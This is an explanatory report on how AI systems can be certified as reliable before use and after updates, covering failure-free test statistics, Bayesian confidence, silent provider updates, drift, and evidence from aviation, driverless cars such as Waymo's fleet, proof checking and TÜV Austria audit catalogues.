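# Certifying the reliability of AI systems before use and after updates

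## What it means to certify an AI system, and what counts as an update

Certifying an AI system means formally finding that it meets a stated standard for a stated use. The certifying body needs legal authority, or enough standing that others accept its word, and it often has to decide before the system has a long history. For example, suppose a vendor offers a clinic a model that reads chest X-rays and flags possible tumours. The model did well on the vendor's test set, but it has never run on the clinic's patients or with its scanner, and the vendor plans to replace it with a newer version within months. If the clinic waits for a record long enough to trust, the version that produced the record will be gone. If it relies on the test scores, it has to work out how well they predict the model's performance on its own patients, and do so again after the replacement.

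### Reliability, failure and confidence

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions of use. The *failure probability* is one minus the reliability, the chance that the system fails on one case, mile or request drawn from its real conditions of use. Both depend heavily on those conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. The *domain of use* is the set of tasks, users and conditions for which someone claims reliability. For the clinic, this might be frontal X-rays of adult outpatients, from a named type of scanner, with a radiologist reading each image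 afterwards.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, missed tumours and false alarms. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. Passing a child as an adult is a legal matter for the regulator, while stopping an adult takes a little staff time. The paper therefore tests the two errors separately, and the clinic would benefit from doing the same.

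*Confidence* is how strongly the evidence supports a claim that the failure probability lies below a stated limit. It is easily confused with reliability because both are expressed as percentages. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control policies, distinguishes the limit, which is how much failure the user will tolerate, from the confidence level, which accounts for the uncertainty of testing only a finite number of cases. In the claim "fails less than once in 100, with 95% confidence", the limit is once in 100 and the confidence level is 95%.

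How often an AI system may acceptably fail is a value judgement that cannot be settled by testing. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before testing, so that the result is a definite pass or fail. Levy and Perl find no acceptable failure probability specified in the EU's AI Act, China's rules or the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST.

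### Certifying a system, a process or a person

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, defines certification as an independent body's attestation that an organisation or its personnel, systems or products meet objective standards. These are very different things to certify. A certificate for the developer's process, called a management-system certificate, shows the clinic that the vendor assesses risks and keeps orderly records, but it gives no failure probability for the X-ray model. The report warns that people often mistake such certificates for product certificates, although separate international standards govern the two. A process certificate can outlast any single version, which is useful for a product that changes every few months, but for the same reason it is weak evidence about the version now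 running.

Certifying a person is different again. A radiologist's licence rests on examinations and supervised practice, and it belongs to one individual, who remains the same person from year to year. The word "licensing" causes some confusion. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, it means mandatory certification of an AI system before release and is not meant as a comparison to doctors or lawyers.

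### How many failure-free tests are enough

The simplest test of a system is to run it on many cases and see whether it ever fails. Let p be the failure limit, n the number of cases and c the confidence wanted. A system that fails with probability exactly p gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse system has a smaller chance still. The tester wants a system at or beyond the limit to slip through no more often than 1 − c, and so sets

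(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p),

which the tester rounds up to a whole number.

| Failure limit | Failure-free cases for 95% confidence | Failure-free cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, a rule of thumb that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) also uses. A limit ten times stricter therefore requires ten times as many cases. Running enough tests is feasible for some safety equipment. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the number of tests needed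 for 99% confidence at between 10,000 and 100,000, in line with the table. For events as rare as fatal car crashes, the number of cases needed is too large to be practical.

To bound the rate of missed tumours, the clinic needs 299 X-rays that contain a tumour. If one patient in 200 has one, the clinic must collect images from about 60,000 patients, unless a hospital archive can supply enough of these X-rays.

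A test can allow a failure, but it then needs more cases to show the same limit on the failure rate. *CORE-RL* gives the standard bound for tests with some failures. By that bound, a single failure among 299 cases raises the upper limit from 1 in 100 to about 1.6 in 100. A tester who wants to allow one failure and still show 1 in 100 needs 473 cases, and has to decide this before the test. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test, so a vendor who submits twenty such models in turn has a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

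The confidence that goes with that 5% is *classical* confidence, a property of the test procedure. Kalra and Paddock use the same formula in *Driving to Safety*, a study of driverless cars from the research organisation RAND. They note that once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the stated range or does not, which is why statisticians call the figure a confidence level rather than a probability.

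The clinic would probably rather know how likely it is that this particular model is good enough. This probability is called *Bayesian* confidence, and calculating it requires a starting opinion. The assessor gives each possible failure probability some weight before testing, then multiplies each weight by the chance that a system with that failure probability would have produced the observed results. Suppose the model's failure probability can only be 1 in 200 or 1 in 50, and the limit is 1 in 100. An assessor who initially gives 1 in 200 a 10% chance reaches about 91% confidence after 299 cases without a failure, and one who starts at 50% reaches about 99%. Classical confidence is 95% for both. Few assessors can defend a complete set of starting weights, so Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, ask for only a few commitments, such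 as how sure the assessor is that the developers met their own target. They then work out the lowest confidence consistent with those commitments.

### When the formula holds

The test cases have to be drawn at random from real use. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of patients under 75 and on 3% of older ones. On a test set with one older patient in ten, it fails 0.75% of the time, which is within a limit of 1 in 100. In a clinic where four patients in ten are older, it fails 1.5% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting the test cases into classes and re-weighting the results by how often each class should occur in use. This works if the tester knows the real mix and has enough cases in every class. With one older patient in ten, a test of 299 cases would include only about 30 older patients, and 30 results without a failure rule out only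 failure probabilities above roughly 1 in 10.

The patients can vary in difficulty, because a case picked at random from the whole stream always has the same overall chance of going wrong. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues took equal numbers of faces from each year of age rather than picking at random, so they treat the formula as a rule of thumb.

Independence is a stronger requirement. Salako and Zhao list several reasons why software failures come in clusters. For example, an early error can corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions can change to ones the software handles badly and stay that way for a while. A driverless car may make one mistake after another when the weather suddenly changes. In a clinical test, 299 images from 40 patients provide much less evidence than 299 images from 299 patients. The harm from wrongly assuming independence varies. Salako and Zhao find cases in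 which the assumption still gives a suitably cautious answer, but testers can't know whether theirs is one of them without examining it.

Testers must also be able to recognise failures. A missed tumour looks like a correct all-clear until a later scan or biopsy shows otherwise. If reviewers catch only half of the model's errors, 299 cases with no detected errors support an upper limit of 1 in 50 on the error rate, rather than the claimed 1 in 100.

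Finally, the system must stay the same during and after the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set their software's decision threshold after seeing the test results, choosing the point at which no under-age face passed, and they acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. Even a repair makes earlier evidence less certain because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, it may introduce a new fault with no upper limit on the harm. They add that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in the fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

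### Kinds of update, and who can see them

An *update* is any change to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), instructions, tools or surrounding software that can alter the system's behaviour. Many products are built on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that another company runs and that the product's vendor does not fully control. Changes made by either company can therefore affect the system the clinic uses.

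| What changes | Example | What the user can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider retrains the model, or compresses it to run more cheaply | A new version name, if the provider issues one; compression often goes unannounced |
| Instructions | The provider edits the hidden text that accompanies every request | Little beyond a change in the answers |
| Tools and surrounding software | A new search source, safety filter or rule for routing requests between models | Sometimes a release note, often nothing |
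| The underlying model | The vendor moves its product to another foundation model, or the provider points an old name at a new one | Whatever the vendor passes on; the product's name may stay the same |

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked what nine large model providers disclose. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names. Five document a way to keep using one fixed version, and two publish a central list showing which version a general name currently refers to. One general name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. An outsider could not confirm, for any of the nine providers, that the model now answering requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. These findings come from public documents and ordinary access, so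 a hospital with a good contract might learn more.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a 2025 study, measured actual changes to language models rather than disclosed ones. Researchers queried 189 access points to the models every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities the models gave to single words. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the access points. Two of the companies they asked declined to give details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. Most access points showed no change, and a shift in word probabilities does not necessarily affect any answer that matters to a user.

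In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models for bias in September 2025 by having them judge start-up companies, then checked them again a year later. The providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the original route. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size, even with byte-identical prompts. Providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months. Four models are a small sample, and Facchini cannot say what caused the change in the fourth, but the findings matter to a buyer planning to rely on one version for several years.

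An update can improve an AI system's average performance and still do harm by introducing *regressions*, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports from earlier research that newer language models show regressions even where their overall scores rise. A radiologist who has learned which images the old model handled well may wrongly trust the new one on some of those images.

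### Drift without an update

A *frozen system* is one whose behaviour-determining parts do not change after certification; regulators also call it "locked". Freezing removes updates, but it leaves *drift*, a change in measured performance over time. An update is something a person or company does to the system. Drift is something that shows up in the results, and it may have an update behind it or none. (Usage varies: Facchini applies the word to the providers' own changes.)

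A frozen model's failure rate can drift as its patients change. If the share of patients over 75 at the clinic rises from one in ten to four in ten over some years, the failure rate doubles from 0.75% to 1.5% even though the code stays the same. A new scanner or a new disease can also raise the failure rate. The link between image and diagnosis may shift too, so that a shadow that used to mean one illness now more often means another. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the usual defence: engineers compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. This alarm detects unfamiliar inputs, which may or may not produce errors. The paper concludes that stopping all updates does not solve the problem, because the model then gradually becomes less suited to the conditions in which it is used.

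### Six views and two questions of fact

Some people would trust a system only after a long *track record* of real operation, because tests cannot catch the rarest failures. Others would certify a system by testing it before release. Another proposal is to license AI much as boards license professionals, through examination and supervised practice. Those who worry most about updates would keep the tested system unchanged and require *recertification*, which means certifying it again, after any change. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices seek approval for listed changes in advance, and some would extend that approach. Others would release systems early and monitor them closely.

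These people disagree partly over values, such as who should bear the risk while evidence accumulates. But much of the dispute is about whether results before release predict results in use, and how much of the evidence still applies after an update. If tests predict poorly, the clinic's 299 clean X-rays are weak evidence of how the system will perform in use, however carefully the tester drew them. A long record is also of little use after the vendor replaces the model, if little of that evidence still applies to the new one.

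## The case for trusting only a long record of use

The argument for trusting only a long record comes from aviation and nuclear engineering, where software was replacing mechanical or electrical controls. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA made the argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini made it in a paper on critical software in general. Both pairs conclude that when a task tolerates only extremely rare failures, nobody can test a system for long enough to show that it meets the standard. Littlewood and Strigini add that even a team that had built a good enough system would not know it until after a very large amount of real use.

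### One failure in a billion hours

The usual requirement for a critical aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Their figures imply that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in those 30 years.

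By the rule of thumb in the previous section, 95% confidence takes about 3/p hours without a failure, which here is 3 billion hours. One computer running continuously would need about 342,000 years, and the whole fleet would supply only a thirtieth of the hours over its service life. A track record is therefore also insufficient if the limit is strict enough. After 30 years without a failure, the fleet's owners could claim only that the failure rate is below about 3 per 100 million hours, which is thirty times the required limit.

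Butler and Finelli use a somewhat stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculate only how long a tester would wait on average to see a single failure. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They say such systems cost too much for anyone to test more than about ten copies at once.

Under Bayesian reasoning, a failure-free test gives little reason to expect a program to run far longer than the test did, unless the observer was already confident that it would. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer must start out almost that confident. In one of their examples, the observer must give the program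 a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins.

### Why debugging and backup versions don't shorten the wait

One way engineers have tried to get around this is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried it on a program whose chance of failing on a single input had dropped from 98% after one fix to under 0.1% after six. If the trend held, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that hardly ever cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

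Another idea is to have three teams each write a version of the program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

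Testers also cannot establish independence by watching for joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a shared fault makes two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would think the system about 300 times more reliable than it is.

Aviation authorities responded by certifying flight software without an estimate of how likely it is to fail. They require documented good practice in design and testing instead, because they judged that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors well enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that defenders of this policy had started citing the pair's own argument to support it. Littlewood and Strigini accept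 that good practice is a reasonable way to build reliable software, but they had found little hard evidence of how much each practice helps.

The same article clarifies that the pair had not proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, although other writers had commonly credited them with one, often 1 failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the budget. By 2011, faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible, but testers then have to consider whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are correct.

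### From flight hours to road miles

Driving looks easier, because cars crash far more often than airliners. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour. The first row below gives their result, and the other rows apply their formula to the injury and crash rates.

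| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

These are minimum distances because they assume no failures. A single death would raise the first figure to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it lies below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a tester would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

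Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show by test-driving alone that their cars are safe. They call for new testing methods and for regulation that can adapt as evidence comes in, rather than concluding that the cars must stay off the road.

### What prior knowledge is worth

The RAND calculation leaves out anything an assessor might know about a car before it is driven. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much test driving that knowledge could save. As in Salako and Zhao's method, the assessor makes only a limited commitment, here a level of confidence that the car has already met its engineering goal, which in the example is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. In the least favourable case that fits this commitment, the car either just meets the goal or is just too dangerous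 to accept.

The required distance then follows from the odds. Let p be the highest acceptable death rate per mile and g the goal. Without any deaths, the miles needed are approximately

n = ln(final odds ÷ starting odds) / (p − g).

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and a starting confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 2.1, and its natural logarithm is 0.75. Dividing that by the difference between the human rate and a hundredth of the human rate gives 69 million miles. The 10% and 90% rows below are Zhao and colleagues' results, and the other two rows come from the same formula.

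| Starting confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Fatality-free miles needed to show it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly the RAND distance, while one who starts at 95% needs no driving at all. The source of the starting figure therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the figure could rest partly on a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They also mention simulation and the history of similar products.

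That history is hard to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier successes. For the cars in this example, that would mean eight earlier models, each known to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. By the classical formula, showing that for one model would take 27.5 billion fatality-free miles. A starting confidence of 90% therefore has to come mostly from engineering analysis, and assessors will disagree about how much confidence that analysis justifies.

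The method is also demanding once people have died. Suppose a company wants to show a death rate 20% below the human one, and its cars have been in 43 fatal accidents. Classical statistics requires about 5 billion miles in total. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion, even with 90% starting confidence. It allows for the possibility that a car that met its goal would be nearly perfect, and 43 fatal accidents would be very strong evidence against such a car.

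All these distances apply to a single, unchanging version of the car. A later section discusses whether miles driven by an old version can count towards a new one.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the best-documented record of any driverless fleet. Waymo (2026) reported in March on just over 170 million miles without a human driver, and its figures through June cover 271.3 million, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

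| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |

Waymo bases the expected numbers on police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the injury figures for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Waymo's own count includes every crash in which something touches a moving Waymo car, whoever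 was at fault.

Some differences remain. The mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but Waymo has no mileage figures for such drivers, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. The 95% reduction is based on only about three crashes, so even if the benchmark is right, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

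The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, estimated in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The institute's researchers threw out duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged, case by case, which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

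The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, which is reassuring because the researchers classified the crashes themselves. However, they still relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies publish none, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for them. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

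Waymo's record combines miles driven by a long series of software and hardware releases. Waymo pools them because dividing the miles would leave too few for each release, and it notes that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the company's cars have made the roads safer so far. It gives weaker evidence about the version on the road today, which may be better or worse than the average of its predecessors. Some changes have come through recalls, which are described in the section on early release. In March the fleet was driving a little over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a single version would have to run unchanged on every car for about sixteen months to cover the RAND distance.

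### Too few miles to judge deaths

The total of 271.3 million miles is very close to the RAND minimum of 275 million, but it does not show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so a count of one or two would prove little. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference, and it reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries. For now, it cites a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulated results are useful evidence, but they do not add to the record of actual driving.

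The human rate to use for comparison is also uncertain. The national figure includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. If human driving on those streets is safer than the national average, more miles are needed.

Someone also has to decide which deaths count. In August 2026, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a man died in Dallas after, according to police, another car struck him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. His death belongs in the record if the rule counts every contact regardless of fault, but it might not if the rule counts only crashes the driverless car caused. When only about three deaths are expected, one such decision can change the conclusion.

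A count of crashes also leaves out details that assessors need. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets a car's plan go ahead or steps in. A log that records only "failure" doesn't show whether the monitor braked unnecessarily or missed a real hazard. They find that assessors who use such a log can end up dangerously overconfident even when they try to be cautious. Better logging solves only part of the problem, because when the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, someone still has to work out what would have happened without the braking, and may get it wrong.

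### Someone has to go first

The most obvious objection to requiring a long record before allowing use is that only use can produce the record. In self-driving cars, trained test drivers help to some extent because they can take over before a crash. But engineers then have to work out whether the car would have crashed without the intervention, as Kalra and Paddock point out, and the miles no longer show directly how the car performs alone.

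Delaying the release of autonomous vehicles can also harm people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that widespread use would improve safety faster by giving the cars more miles to learn from. Waymo cites a RAND study whose modelling found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument assumes that the cars are already slightly safer when released, and showing this may take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

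A gradual release limits the danger. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers would kill someone about every 9 million miles, so a small fleet would reveal the problem after a death or two. Most of the 275 million miles are needed to judge cars whose death rates are close to the human rate. Salako and Muhammad describe a procedure from Peter Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with few cars, and each period of safe driving justifies a somewhat larger fleet for the next. This suits driving because each accident is small compared with the total harm at stake, but the 1993 argument still applies in full to a system whose first failure could be a catastrophe.

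### Most tasks need much less

Few AI systems have to meet aviation's standard. The X-ray model in the previous section needed only 299 tumour images without a miss to support a limit of 1 in 100 on its miss rate. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles on farms or industrial sites, which might need to fail less than once in 1,000 miles. An assessor with good prior evidence could show that in under 1,000 miles, while one with no prior evidence would need about 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini observe that human surgeons are fallible enough that even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk.

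Engineers can also design systems so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants therefore needed separate safety mechanisms to provide the rest of the protection.

Testers may be able to confirm that a system meets even a very strict limit if it acts rarely and they can run it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a program that makes one decision a day, testing each decision in a tenth of a second cuts the wait for a one-in-a-billion failure from over a million years to 1.3 years. They add that someone must also judge whether each answer is right, which may take far longer than producing it.

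The number of uses matters as much as the failure probability. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000 would do so a hundred times a day if it held a million conversations daily. A regulator might well decide that this rate is too high, even though the chatbot's makers could test for it in an afternoon if they had a reliable way of marking the answers.

### Checking the answer instead of the system

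For some tasks, nobody needs to know how often the system fails, because a user can easily check each answer before relying on it. Mathematics is the clearest example. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of important results that a computer can check. The system writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a separate program rejects the proof unless each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

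The AI's reliability then affects only how much computing time is needed. If a model writes nine bad proofs for every good one, the checker rejects the nine. Updates cause no difficulty either, because the checker treats proofs from the new version exactly as it treated those from the old. People still have to trust the checker, but it is usually much smaller than the AI model, changes much less often and can build up a long record of its own.

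This works only where checking is much easier than finding the answer, and where someone can check before any harm occurs. The X-ray clinic has no such check, since confirming an all-clear may take a biopsy or a year's wait. A driverless car has to brake immediately, so no one can inspect the decision first. Many other tasks fall in between. For instance, a programmer can test AI-written code, but the tests cover only the cases someone thought to include.

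Even in mathematics, a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement is the one people cared about. Suppose a mathematician wants a theorem about all prime numbers, but a slip in the formal definition of "prime" means that no number satisfies it. The theorem is then true simply because there are no such "primes", and the checker will accept a proof of a few lines. A person who understands the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, though not the thousands of steps in between.

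The gap is wider when the proof concerns a machine. A proof about a car's braking software applies to a formal description of the car and the road, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993, and the real road may differ from that description. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem at the time. In their 2011 article, they noted that methods of proof had since improved a good deal, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

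## The case for certifying by tests before release

Most AI systems do work in which people can tolerate a measurable rate of error. A developer can show with a few hundred test images that an X-ray reader misses fewer than one tumour in 100, without waiting for years of use. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that such a test should be the core of any certificate. They complained that the EU's draft AI Act demanded a huge volume of documents but set no testable level of quality. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine-learning researchers in Austria. Doms works for TÜV Austria, an inspection company that now offers certificates based on the paper's argument.

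### A domain, a minimum and a random sample

In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule and can sometimes prove that it is correct. Training a model gives no such guarantee. A model may handle three or four similar inputs well and fail on another that lies between them. Nessler and colleagues compare it to a knife that was developed on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons but can't cut one variety of apple. To find out how often the knife fails in household kitchens, someone has to try it on vegetables picked at random from those kitchens.

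They therefore ask for a description of the domain of use precise enough for an independent engineer to collect a random case. For a system that reads X-rays, this would include the type of machine, how staff position patients, and the patients' ethnicity. They also want a minimum level of performance, which the developer derives from the harm each kind of error could cause. The test must use random cases that neither the model nor its developers have seen.

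They therefore oppose a fixed official test set. If a valuable certificate depends on a known set of cases, information about those cases will get into training, and the scores will become meaningless. They also reject the popular idea that a representative training set makes a model fair, because training does not give every example equal influence. They would instead let developers train on any data they like and measure fairness on the finished model. They still value human oversight, record-keeping and security, but put testing first.

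### How one statistical scheme works

Levy and Perl, who want a public authority to set the limits, also describe how a tester would check them. They write δ for the highest acceptable failure probability and ε for the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as a given amount of glare or sensor noise. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which relies on a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images. The test has four steps:

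1. The tester draws images of pedestrians at random from the conditions of use and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each image, a program creates many random variations within ε. It records how much confidence the network gives to the most likely wrong answer each time.
3. The program checks whether these confidence scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary. It then uses the curve to estimate how often a variation would make the network give a wrong answer, even if none of the variations tried did so.
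4. The program averages these estimates over all the images and adds a safety margin. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average.

The system passes if the result is no higher than δ. The tester needs the network's outputs but not its weights. On networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the method's estimates came within 1% of the exact answer. They took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

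The result covers only part of the system's true failure rate, although Levy and Perl describe it as an upper bound on the whole. Step 1 discards every image that the network initially gets wrong. A network that misses one pedestrian in ten in perfect conditions could still pass, provided it keeps recognising the other nine through glare and noise, so a buyer would also need an ordinary accuracy test. The certificate also leaves out deliberate attacks, fairness and any conditions outside ε. For conditions outside ε, Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects when the car has left the certified range and makes it carry out a safe manoeuvre.

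The safety margin is expensive. Even if no variation ever changes an answer, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(1 / (1 − c)) / (2δ²)

images for confidence c. For a limit of 1 in 100 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 15,000 images, compared with 299 by the failure-free formula. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very cautious and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. For the brake they adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. If that were one in a billion images, 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion of them. The brake is only an illustration, and they did not run the test.

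Language models cause a different problem. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the confidence scores often did not follow a bell curve, even after rescaling. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values, but the formal guarantee no longer held. Levy and Perl suggest testing a related variation whose scores usually do follow the curve, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. That would restore the guarantee for the new variation, but it would not cover typing errors.

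The system needs a new certificate after a material update or a change in the domain of use. The tester samples the new version and applies the same δ and ε, without counting any of the old result. Levy and Perl expect this to be practical because the test is automatic, but someone still has to learn of updates and decide which are material.

### Audit catalogues

TÜV Austria already audits AI systems that companies are using. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented its first catalogue of requirements, which covered only models trained on examples with known answers, in uses where failure would do little harm. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. It covers software security, ethics and privacy, but its core is the random-sample test that Nessler and colleagues proposed.

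A test score depends on the mix of cases in the sample, so a certificate has to state how the tester chose the sample. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a factory paints 80% of its metal parts blue and 20% red. A scratch detector that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores 80% on a random sample of the factory's output, but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

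Sample size matters too. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90%. A model that gets 94 cases out of 100 right does not pass, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. A model that gets 188 out of 200 right has the same score but passes, because the chance of doing so well by luck falls to about 3%.

Schweighofer and colleagues say that test results cannot carry over to an updated model, so the new version needs its own test. As with the vendor who submits twenty models, repeated testing gives poor versions more chances to pass by luck. One remedy they propose is to divide the 5% chance of wrongly passing a model among successive versions. A company might give half to the first version and a quarter to each of the next two. By the failure-free formula, the first version then needs 368 cases instead of 299 to show a failure rate of at most 1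 in 100. The second version needs 437 cases if the first fails, but only 327 if the first passes, because the first version's share is then added to its own.

This correction is manageable even for frequent updates. A company that split the 5% equally among 52 weekly versions would need 692 cases for the first version and fewer for each later one, as long as the versions kept passing. It would be much harder to find hundreds of new cases every week and experts to establish the right answers.

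TÜV Austria's certificate states that a system meets the company's own certification catalogue, but this does not establish compliance with the AI Act. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) adds that the full catalogue is not public, so outside auditors cannot apply it. A buyer can read about the method but has to trust the company on the details.

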